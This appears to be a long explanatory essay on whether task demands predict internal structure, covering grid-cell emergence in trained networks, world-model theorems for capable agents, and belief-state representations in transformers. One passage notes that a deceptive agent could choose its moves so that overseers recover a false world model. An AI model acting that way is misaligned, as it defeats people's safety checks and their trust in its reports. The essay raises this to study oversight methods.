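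Their explanation starts from the outputs the network must produce. Any pattern across a floor is a sum of waves with different directions and wavelengths. A simple bump of activity contains mainly long waves. Subtracting a wider bump to make the surround removes the longest waves, so the strongest remaining waves all have about the same wavelength. A network that has to produce such outputs efficiently will represent those waves. If its activity cannot be negative, the best combination is three waves with directions 60 degrees apart, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

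*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how much the task contributed to the emergence of grid cells. The researchers trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the training method and how the network had to report its position. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a high grid score. Most networks learned to track their position, but few developed anything like a grid.

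Whether networks developed grids depended on the form of their output. Networks that reported their position as ordinary coordinates, or as an angle and a distance, did not develop them, and neither did those that used place cells without a surround. The earlier papers described place cells with a surround as the difference between two bumps of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code scaled each bump to have the same total. When they trained networks on the published formula, they got no grids. A bump twice as wide as another and just as high has four times the volume, so subtracting it leaves an output that is negative on average, and this uniform part swamps the waves that would produce a grid. Scaling the bumps to the same total removes the uniform part.

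They also closely searched the settings at which the theory allows grids to form. Out of 1,086 runs, only one did better than the networks trained with the original code's formula, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different random starting weights did poorly. When they made the simulated place cells more realistic, with fields of various sizes and several fields per cell, the networks tracked their position just as accurately but had no grid cells.

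Almost all of the successful networks developed only one grid module, whereas real animals have several. The spacing of that module's grid depended on the width the programmers chose for the place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that people probably would not have predicted grid cells from such networks without already knowing about them.

However, an earlier study had found that networks of this type predict neural activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Researchers make these predictions by finding the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches each neuron. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that networks with more varied activity do better simply because they offer more patterns to combine. Among the five architectures they compared, those with more varied activity tended to score higher, which they described as preliminary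 evidence. This method has a limitation similar to that of probes. A good fit shows that one can construct a neuron's activity from the network's, but the brain and the network may still work differently.

### The reply

Ben Sorscher and his co-authors published a reply, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered it in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). According to that paper, Sorscher's group took the complaint to be about undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that its theory already explained when grids would fail to appear. The group also argued that grids survive changes in the width of the place cells, and it released code in which place cells without a surround produced grids.

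Schaeffer and colleagues answered that their main objection was to presenting grids as a natural result of path integration when they came from improbable outputs chosen to produce them, rather than to fine-tuning. The widths tested in the reply ranged only from 11 to 13 cm, while their own ranged from 8 to 20 cm. When they repeated their test with networks four times as large, to match the reply, grids again appeared at some widths and not others. The grids from the new code were square and depended on *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training. Without dropout, the network still tracked its position, but the grids disappeared.

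The strongest point in their favour comes from Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments, which included a network that does no path integration and only transforms place-cell activity through a single layer. This network also developed hexagonal grids when its inputs had a surround and its connections could not be negative. Tracking position is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to develop grids.

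This doesn't refute the theory of how the outputs produce hexagons. Sorscher and colleagues stated in a short note on the first page of their 2023 paper that centre-surround outputs are essential, though they left this out of its highlights and summary. But it does matter whether real place cells have the two properties the theory assumes: they have a surround, and together they represent every part of the room in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues consider both assumptions biologically unlikely. In a separate paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

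### Where the dispute stands

Dorrell and Whittington think the two sides are closer than they appear. They don't regard sensitivity to settings as a fatal objection, since the brain might have the right settings, but they agree that place cells with a surround are a serious weakness. They also think path integration explains why all the grids in a real module line up, which the outputs alone cannot explain. Without path integration, the theories produce two groups of grids, rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Models that combine path integration with a suitable way of encoding position produce grids that all line up.

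To find out which assumptions lead to which code, they searched directly for the best representation under different conditions, always requiring activity to be nonnegative and limited in total. When there were fewer neurons than positions, they found:

| | Later neurons can use only a simple weighted sum | Later neurons can respond to combinations of cells |
|---|---|---|
| No path integration | Place cells | Cells with many irregular fields |
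| Path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

When neurons were plentiful, place cells were best in every case, even when the task required path integration. Grid cells therefore depend on a shortage of neurons as well as on the task. This agrees fairly well with a 2022 proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues that networks would need other constraints besides path integration to form grid cells, including a very large coding range and resistance to errors. In 2023, another group led by Schaeffer trained networks under several such constraints, and the networks developed multiple grid-cell modules without simulated place cells as targets.

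In standard networks trained on path integration, *band cells*, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor, appear to do the path integration, and the network can still track its position without its grid cells. In 2025, Tianhao Chu and colleagues explained that these networks split movement across the floor into movements along two separate directions, track each with a ring attractor, and build the grids from the results. In the models that match the brain's wiring, the grid cells themselves do the path integration. A trained network can therefore reproduce the brain's grid pattern while using a different mechanism. No model yet accounts for all the main features of grid cells together.

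Whether grid cells emerge in the latest networks still depends on the settings. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports grid-like units in every network trained with the original settings, whatever the random starting weights. But one change to the model reduced the number of grid cells from 58 to 3, and another left none, while place cells emerged under nearly all settings. Agreement between networks that differ only in their starting weights is therefore weak evidence that the task determines the result. Grids could also appear without direct information about movement, apparently because successive sensory inputs changed smoothly enough to reveal it.

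### What the theorists had to add

The most successful of these predictions began with facts about nervous systems. Jeffress proposed that the brain uses the slowness of nerve fibres to measure time. Harper and McAlpine had to add head size, sound frequency and neural noise to explain why small mammals use a different method. The theorists who proposed the ring attractor already knew that rats had cells tuned to direction, so they only had to explain how such cells could remember and update a heading.

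The level of detail a theorist tries to predict also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will have some representation of round, red objects, but that representation could be spread over individual neurons in many ways. Similarly, tracking heading requires states that form a circle, but many different circuits could provide them. Which one a brain uses depends on factors such as energy, the number of neurons and the accidents of evolution. Schaeffer and colleagues would expect networks and brains to match neuron by neuron only if the demands of the task outweighed all these factors, which is related to the claim that harder tasks leave fewer solutions.

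Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton came close to predicting grid cells in 1997, eight years before the cells were discovered. They were trying to extend the attractor from headings to positions. Headings repeat after a full turn, but positions can extend indefinitely, and a brain has a limited number of neurons. If the same neurons represented one patch of ground after another, each would fire at regular intervals across the floor. Their model implied that these firing locations would form a square lattice, rather than the triangular one later found in grid cells.

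## Theorems that capable agents must have world models

The theorists who predicted neural circuits already knew a lot about nerve cells. Nobody knows as much about AI systems that don't exist yet, so some researchers try to prove properties of those systems from their performance alone.

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth turned this into a research programme. Evolution, training and market competition all favour systems that do well, so a theorem about every system that does well also applies to what these processes produce. Wentworth wanted such theorems to establish which parts an agent has, such as a goal or a world model, what passes between the parts, and how they relate to the agent's neurons or transistors. He thought the existing theorems pointed in a similar direction but had large gaps. For example, *coherence theorems* apply to an agent if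 no other strategy would do better in one possible world without doing worse in another. They prove that such an agent behaves as though it maximised expected utility, but not that it calculates expected utility internally.

### The Good Regulator Theorem

An early attempt to prove more came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that controlling a system, such as the traffic around an airport, requires making a model of it. They thought the brain must also make models to keep an animal alive.

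In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the system is in some state, the regulator takes an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds when the *entropy* of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to actions a model.

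The proof starts by supposing that the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then make outcomes more predictable by favouring the action that leads to the more common outcome. If there are two outcomes, moving from a 60–40 split to a 70–30 split lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator cannot be improved this way, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random therefore has no benefit, and the simplest optimal regulator always picks the same one.

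"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves that a good regulator needs no randomness, which is a much weaker claim than the one in its title. By Conant and Ashby's definition, a regulator is a model of a system if it takes the same action whenever the system is in the same state. For example, suppose a wine cellar stays at 12 degrees in any weather as long as its door is shut. A regulator that always keeps the door shut is optimal, and it counts as a model of the weather because it takes the same action in every state of the weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

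Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex. Their proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it never has to infer it from incomplete evidence, which is what we usually need a model for.

### Three ways to repair it

Wentworth pointed out these problems in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and added conditions that do force a regulator to keep something worth calling a model. His regulator receives information in two parts, and it must decide what to remember from the first before it learns from the second which decision it faces.

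Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random. The first lands heads two times in three, the second one time in three. The regulator watches some tosses and later gets the chance to bet on which coin it was. The probability that it is the first coin is 2/3 after a single head and 4/5 after two heads. A ticket that costs 70 pence and pays £1 if it is the first coin is a bad buy after one head and a good buy after two, so the regulator's memory has to distinguish these cases. But the probability is also 2/3 after heads, heads, tails. The best answer to every bet is then the same as after a single head, so it would waste space to remember which of these two sequences occurred.

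Wentworth proved that if the later decisions are varied enough, and the regulator makes optimal choices while storing as little as possible, its memory must be equivalent to a belief state, a probability distribution over the system's states given what the regulator has observed. The memory can encode this distribution in any way. The result shows what information the regulator holds internally, but Wentworth had to assume part of the internal structure, that the regulator has a memory and minimizes what it stores there.

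Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the *internal model principle*. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that, under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of what generates them. For example, a controller that cancels a steady hum forever must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. The principle applies to the controller's mechanism as well as the information it holds, but it depends on perfect control.

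In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues dropped the extra conditions and accepted a weaker conclusion. They proved that if an agent can keep itself and its environment within acceptable limits indefinitely, an observer can interpret the agent's states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what the agent senses. Even a doorstop qualifies, but it has only one state, so the observer has to attribute one unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Their theorem can cover every good regulator because they claim only that an observer can treat the regulator as if it had beliefs.

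### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that can pursue many goals, rather than one system to regulate. They showed that an outsider can use the agent's choices to work out how its world behaves.

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the term "world model" can refer to anything from a simulator to a system that generates video. Richens and colleagues use it specifically to mean an approximation of the environment's *transition probabilities*, which are the chances of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action.

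The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen, turning on the dishwasher and returning to the charger. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

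Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, but nothing about how it works. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, so the failure rate δ limits its regret. If the best possible policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose we want to know how often a lift comes when a robot presses the button in the lobby. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

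- Turn left first, then press the button ten times, with the lift coming at most *k* times.
- Turn right first, then press the button ten times, with the lift coming more than *k* times.

The robot has to get back to the lobby before each press, but it can't influence how often the lift comes. Its only real decision is which way to turn at the start.

Suppose the lift comes 70 per cent of the time. The chance that it comes more than six times in ten is 65 per cent, and the chance that it comes more than seven times is 38 per cent. An optimal robot therefore turns right for every *k* up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. Even a robot with a δ of 0.3 would have to switch at the same point. When *k* is 7, turning left succeeds 62 per cent of the time, so the robot must succeed at least 43 per cent of the time (70 per cent of 62), and turning right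 succeeds at most 38 per cent of the time.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first move adds one. If *P* is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this error bound is about 0.11 for goals of depth 50 and 0.03 for goals of depth 500. Depth matters more than the success rate. An agent with a δ of 0.9 achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it does so for all goals of depth 500, the error is still at most 0.10.

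The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If something happens 1 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 at depth 50 reveals its probability only to within about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. The agent's world model might therefore assign the event a probability of zero. If the event is a disaster, this may be the part of the model that matters most.

### Agents that only look one step ahead

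The bound gives no useful information when *n* is 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better. If an agent is optimal at goals it has to achieve with its very next action, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its policy, even roughly.

This is because the agent only needs to rank its actions. If pushing a door opens it 90 per cent of the time and pulling 20 per cent, the agent should push. It should also push if the figures are 2 per cent and 1 per cent. With longer goals, the agent has to compare probabilities over many attempts, so the right choice depends on how large they are. The regulator of the wine cellar has an even easier task, in which one action is always best.

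Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. They trained agents on different amounts of recorded random movement. At every depth they tested, every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1. The theorem provides no guarantee at that value.

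The procedure still worked. The average error was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate as in the theorem, as agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, at least in a small artificial world, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Causes and alternatives

Transition probabilities leave out some of what we would normally call understanding the world. Suppose the state of a room includes both its temperature and the reading on a thermometer, and the two always change together. A robot could pursue any goal in that room without knowing which causes the other. Knowing this matters a great deal if somebody then puts the thermometer in the fridge, because the reading will fall without the room getting colder.

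In an earlier 2024 paper, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar environment.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also found that even perfect transition probabilities don't settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, a lamp might come on half the time, whether or not the agent presses a button. In one world that fits these probabilities, a hidden coin flip alone decides whether the lamp comes on. In another, pressing the button reverses the coin's result. If the lamp came on without a press, pressing would have made no difference in the first world but would have left the lamp off in the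 second. An agent could be optimal at every goal used in the proof without knowing which world it was in.

### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi mainly wanted to relax the assumptions about competence and observation. His agents need low regret only on average over a set of tasks, they can choose actions at random, and they may see only part of the world.

His proofs also use bets. If an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, an agent that bets on it wins 80 per cent of the time, and one that bets against it wins 20 per cent. The second agent loses three quarters of the success it could have had, so its regret is 0.75. An agent that makes the wrong bet a fifth of the time has a regret of 0.15. In general, when the probability of an event differs from one half by at least γ, always betting the wrong way leads to a regret of at least

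*c*(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can bet the wrong way when one outcome is clearly more likely, but hardly constrains its bets when the odds are close to 50–50.

When the agent observes its whole environment, this gives an upper bound on the average error of the transition probabilities recovered from its choices. The bound shrinks as the goals get longer, but never below the average regret. This makes sense because an agent with low average regret can still be badly wrong about a small part of its world.

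The more important result is for agents that don't see everything. Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door on either the second or the third floor. The doors look identical, but the chance that there is a charger behind the door is 80 per cent on the second floor and 20 per cent on the third. The robot has to bet on whether there is a charger. If its memory is in the same state on both floors, it has to bet the same way on both. Betting yes gives no regret on the second floor and a regret of 0.75 on the third, an average of 0.375. Betting no or choosing at random gives the same average.

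Nayebi calls it *aliasing* when a memory merges two histories like this. His bound multiplies the regret from aliasing by how often it occurs. Here γ is 0.3, so *c*(γ) is 0.75. If 20 per cent of the evaluation cases combine two merged histories with a question whose answers for the two are opposite this clearly, the average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.75 / 2, or 0.075. An agent with a lower average regret can't have a memory that merges the histories in that many cases.

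This is like the argument that a counter needs a different state for each count, except that it allows for mistakes. It also applies more directly to the agent's internals than the theorem of Richens and colleagues does, because it concerns the memory that the agent's choices depend on. But the agents in it are good at a very specific task, in which they report a bet and the environment then carries out a fixed series of actions to settle it. Because this task is prediction, it is less surprising that the agents must carry predictive information.

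The evaluation also has to be balanced. If one answer were almost always right, an agent could do well by always giving it, like the regulator of the wine cellar. Nayebi rules this out by requiring a reasonable share of clear cases for each answer.

### What the bets don't reveal

A belief state contains probabilities, but the bound on aliasing only requires an agent to tell some histories apart. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that this difference is real. For example, an agent might first see a neutral signal and then, whatever it does, see either only zeros or only ones. The chance of zeros is 60 per cent in one version of this environment and 90 per cent in another. The best policy in both is to bet on zeros, so an optimal agent makes the same bets in each, and nobody could tell from those bets which probability is right.

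Recovering the probabilities requires varying the odds. Nayebi gives the agent a choice between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 50 per cent lottery but not to a 70 per cent one, it treats the event's probability as between 50 and 70 per cent. With *K* lotteries spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²).

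This guarantee is useful only if the agent performs very well. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at most 0.05. This limit rises to 0.15 if the average regret is 1 per cent, and to 0.32 if it is 5 per cent. A probability estimate that could be off by 0.32 is close to useless, although the true error might be much smaller than the limit.

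Nayebi also proved that the memories of two agents with vanishing regret must converge, so that we could translate each agent's memory states into the other's. This would be important for anyone hoping to understand one AI system by studying another, but it also requires both memories to be *minimal*, meaning that they merge any two histories that call for the same confident answers to all the questions.

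Low regret implies that a memory makes at least the distinctions the tasks require, and the minimality assumption rules out any others, so only one set of distinctions is possible. But the theorem gives no reason to think that training produces minimal memories. A network with spare capacity can easily retain details that it doesn't need for any task, and if two networks retain different details, we can't translate their states one-to-one.

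Even if both memories are minimal and an invertible translation links them, they may work differently. John Anderson assumed the same kind of translation when he proved that theories of mental pictures and theories of propositions can mimic each other. Two agents could satisfy Nayebi's theorem and still differ as much as those theories did.

### Is regime tracking like emotion?

Another of Nayebi's results covers tasks from different *regimes*, where the right answer to the same question depends on the regime. For example, a berry might be worth picking in one season and poisonous in another. If the agent can't see the season but its history reveals it, an agent with low regret must keep track of the season in memory whenever the season changes a confident answer.

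Nayebi compares such memory to emotion. Fear and hunger last for a while and change how an animal responds to many things at once, and a variable that tracks a regime might do the same. He says these variables resemble "functional primitives of emotion", but adds that this is a claim about how agents are organised, not what they feel.

The comparison with emotions goes well beyond the proof, which applies the bound on aliasing to histories from different regimes. One bit of memory is enough to satisfy the bound. A heating controller with a summer and a winter setting keeps track of a regime. Emotions also affect attention and learning across many activities, but the theorem doesn't require the variable to do any of this. It doesn't even require a separate variable, since the agent could mix information about the regime with everything else it remembers.

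### Random agents in a world they can't see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues more directly. It still requires the agent to be competent at every goal up to a certain depth, but allows the agent to act at random. In that case δ has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide each bet always gets at least half the best possible success rate, even though nothing can be learned from its choices.

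The estimates are also less precise. For a probability of 0.5, a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 51, his bound is about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

He also found simpler goals that are enough for the proof. In the lift example, the robot could choose between a goal that requires the lift to come *r* times in a row and one that requires it to fail to come *s* times in a row. Suppose the robot prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. If it is optimal, the lift must come between about 28 and 32 per cent of the time. When the agent is deterministic and δ is below one half, the error shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem.

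Cifuentes also showed that his result for random agents holds when the agent sees only part of the world. A competent agent would still reveal the true transition probabilities even if every state looked the same to it.

As he acknowledges, this seems very strange. The explanation is that an agent can achieve these goals without seeing anything. There is no time limit, so after its first move it can wander at random until it happens to have made the required number of attempts. It might never know that it had succeeded. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, when it has to know which result is more likely.

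The result depends on defining goals in terms of the real states of the world. If we defined them in terms of what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. Cifuentes also suspects the theorem might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

I think this extension clarifies the original theorem more than it adds to it. In the lift example too, the robot needs to know the odds only for its first move. After that, it just walks and presses a button. These goals are questions about probability framed as tasks. The theorem is valid, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks require the same knowledge.

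### From the policy to the inside of the agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must have a world model. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. But their theorem only shows that the agent's policy encodes the information in a world model. They write that it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information, for example to plan.

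A lookup table could meet the requirements of the proof. In the earlier example of a world with 20 states and 5 actions, and bets about 25 attempts, each of the 2,000 transition probabilities needs 26 bets, one for each value of *k* from 0 to 25. The table therefore needs 52,000 first moves, plus at most 400 entries with directions for getting from each state to any other. An agent using this table would be optimal at every bet, and we could recover an accurate world model from its answers. But it would never predict anything, and it couldn't pursue most other goals.

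The theorem as stated requires competence at every goal up to depth *n*, and no table could contain them all. Cifuentes's formula implies that this small world has more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ goals of depth 50, even counting only those with two alternatives. As with Block's conversation machine, a limit on size would exclude the full table. But the theorem has no such limit, and its proof needs only the small set of bets.

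Richens and colleagues count the small size of this set as a strength. They argue that an agent that has learned a few simple tasks may already know enough, in principle, to do any task. The agent with the table has that knowledge too, but it can't use it without something else that works out the probabilities from the table and plans with them.

They also write that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since its policy depends on its activations. This is true of the activations from many runs taken together. But in any one run, the network only has to decide one bet, such as whether the lift will come more than seven times in ten. It needn't represent the exact probability, or any of the other 1,999 probabilities, so the complete model might exist only in its weights.

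A proof that treats an agent as a single function from inputs to actions can't show what happens in between. Wentworth and Nayebi can prove more about the agent's internal structure because they divide it into a memory and a choice that depends on the memory. To learn more, one could make further assumptions about the agent's parts, or look inside it with probes and interventions, as researchers have done with networks that predict sequences.

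Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions as evidence of a world model may be circular. Researchers who expect an agent to change its behaviour consistently when they edit its supposed model are in effect assuming that it already has a causal model. This objection would be good if researchers only assumed the consistency, but in an experiment they measure it, and the agent can fail the test.

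### Which agents are competent enough?

The agents that Richens and colleagues trained did not meet the theorem's requirements, even in a world of 20 states. It would be hard to find out whether more capable systems do. To calculate an agent's regret, we need to know the best achievable success rate, which usually requires already knowing the transition probabilities, and we can know those in a simulation but not for an office job.

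Real environments also break the other assumptions. The proof requires an agent to return to the same state repeatedly, but an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email often can't undo it, and a doctor can't repeat a patient's first dose of a drug. Chess is finite and fully visible, but pawns can't move backwards, and a chess program only has to be good at winning, not at reaching any series of positions we might name. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to chess programs, so it doesn't settle whether they must look ahead.

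The closest matches are probably agents trained to follow instructions in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language that Richens and colleagues also use to define goals. Some of these agents can follow new instructions without further training, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying their procedure on them.

Nayebi's theorems are a better fit for agents based on language models, which see only part of their environment and often choose at random. He suggests that his lottery method could work with the most advanced agents in realistic settings. For example, we could ask a coding agent to choose between a bet that a program will pass its tests after a certain change and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of winning. We could infer something about what the agent expects from its choices, but not whether it relies on the same expectations when it decides what to change.

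Richens and colleagues hope that people will eventually extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. The more capable the agent, the more accurate the model should be. But this assumes that the agent tries to achieve the goals we give it. A deceptive agent could choose its first moves so that we recovered a false model. An honest agent could also have false beliefs about the world, and Richens and colleagues show that if its choices are nearly optimal given those beliefs, the same procedure recovers the beliefs instead of the truth. To detect either problem, we would have to compare at least some of the recovered probabilities with what actually happens.

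## What sequence predictors learn about hidden states

Theorems about agents are hard to test because few agents are competent enough to meet the theorems' conditions. Networks that predict sequences are easier to study. They all have the same functional requirement, to predict the next symbol. A researcher can invent the process that produces the symbols, work out what a perfect predictor would have to track, and look for that information inside a trained network.

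### Why perfect prediction needs a belief state

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer starts reading at an unknown point and sees only the digits.

If the first two digits are 01, the random digit must come next. If they are 10, the reader can't tell whether the random digit was the 1 or the 0. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after that must be 0 following 010 and 1 following 100. A reader who remembered only the odds of the next digit couldn't tell these cases apart.

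A perfect predictor therefore needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each of the machine's hidden states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from computational mechanics, a theory of what it takes to predict a process. According to the theory, a predictor that relies on its own memory must distinguish any two histories that give different odds for any part of the future, even if they give the same odds for the next symbol.

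Their main example was a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time and moves to each of the others 5 per cent of the time. It then prints the letter of its current state with a probability of 85 per cent, and each of the other letters with a probability of 7.5 per cent. A reader who knows nothing yet gives each state a probability of one third. After an A, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is B, Bayes' theorem updates them like this:

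1. Allow for a possible move. The probability of state A becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.075 × 0.05, or about 0.773. States B and C each get about 0.114.
2. Multiply each by the chance that the state prints a B, which is 0.075 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.075 for C. This gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009.
3. Divide by the total, so that they add up to one. The new belief is 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Reading a B moves beliefs towards the B corner, squeezing the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The next letter squeezes that copy again. After many letters, the possible beliefs form a fractal, in which small parts resemble the whole.

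### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, with sequences of up to ten letters. They recorded the 64 activations in its last layer for every possible sequence, and fitted a single linear map from the activations to the three probabilities. When plotted, the map's outputs reproduced the fractal that the researchers had derived from the process alone, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

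A linear map that combines 64 numbers might produce the fractal by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data also produced the fractal from the remaining 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each sequence was paired with another's belief, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

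Mess3 is an easy case, though, because the belief can be calculated from the probabilities of the next letter. The probability of an A, for example, is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A. A network that outputs the right probabilities must therefore already contain this information. Their other process is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next digit. It prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise.

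The transformer kept these apart. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the belief states (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) and matched the differences in next-digit odds much less well (0.31). But the linear map worked only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers. This makes sense, because the last layer only needs what is relevant to the next digit.

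The theory alone did not guarantee this result. It applies most directly to a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and must carry everything it will need in memory. A transformer can look back at the whole text for every prediction, so in principle it could recompute everything each time. Shai and colleagues therefore treated belief states in transformers as a hypothesis. The task did not require a linear representation either. They report that Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the task with the three digits perfectly without representing belief states linearly.

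### How attention changes the geometry

Each Bayesian update starts from the previous belief, so the updates have to happen in order. But transformers process all positions in parallel, and their attention heads add up information from earlier positions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what attention could do within this limit. They proposed that it starts from the average probabilities and adds a correction for each letter, calculated as if the other letters weren't there.

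In one of their versions of Mess3, the process stays in its state 70 per cent of the time and prints the matching letter 60 per cent of the time. An A raises the probability of state A by 0.27 and lowers each of the others by 0.13. This effect shrinks to 55 per cent of its size with each further step. For an A followed by a B, adding the two effects to the starting probabilities gives 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13 for the three states, while the correct Bayesian answer is 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The sums also form a fractal, but it differs from the one formed by the Bayesian answers.

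Piotrowski and colleagues found both fractals in transformers with a single layer. The activations just after attention matched the sums. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then transformed this pattern into the correct one. The theory also predicted how much attention the network gives to earlier letters, which falls by the same factor at each step back and hardly depends on what the letters are.

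The most interesting prediction concerned processes that usually change state. In such a process, reading an A makes state A less likely at the next step and more likely at the one after, so the correction to the network's beliefs has to alternate between negative and positive. A single attention head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative. As expected, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. Networks with two heads solved this by using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

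This algorithm claim succeeded, but Piotrowski and colleagues could not have derived it from the task alone. They also had to know how attention works, much as Jeffress had to know that nerve impulses are slow. The formula for the sums was less accurate when the letters gave very clear clues to the hidden state, and they have tested it only on small networks.

### Larger models and ordinary text

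All these networks were trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion weights, without training them further. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden process, such as "F Q V F Q", and fitted probes to the activations over the last 5,000. Of the 40 processes they used, 30 were newly designed, so the models are unlikely to have seen those before.

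Across all the models and processes, the best probes reached R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed. Two kinds of change to the part of the activations that the probes read left the models' predictions about as accurate as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. The models therefore seem to use the belief information in their activations.

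The language models don't use all the information they hold when they make predictions. Balcells and colleagues found that a simple readout from inside a model often predicted better than the model's own output. They also compared the models with simple predictors that look only at the last few letters. For most processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters. Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model, sometimes did no better than a predictor that uses only the last letter. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often language models track hidden states in general.

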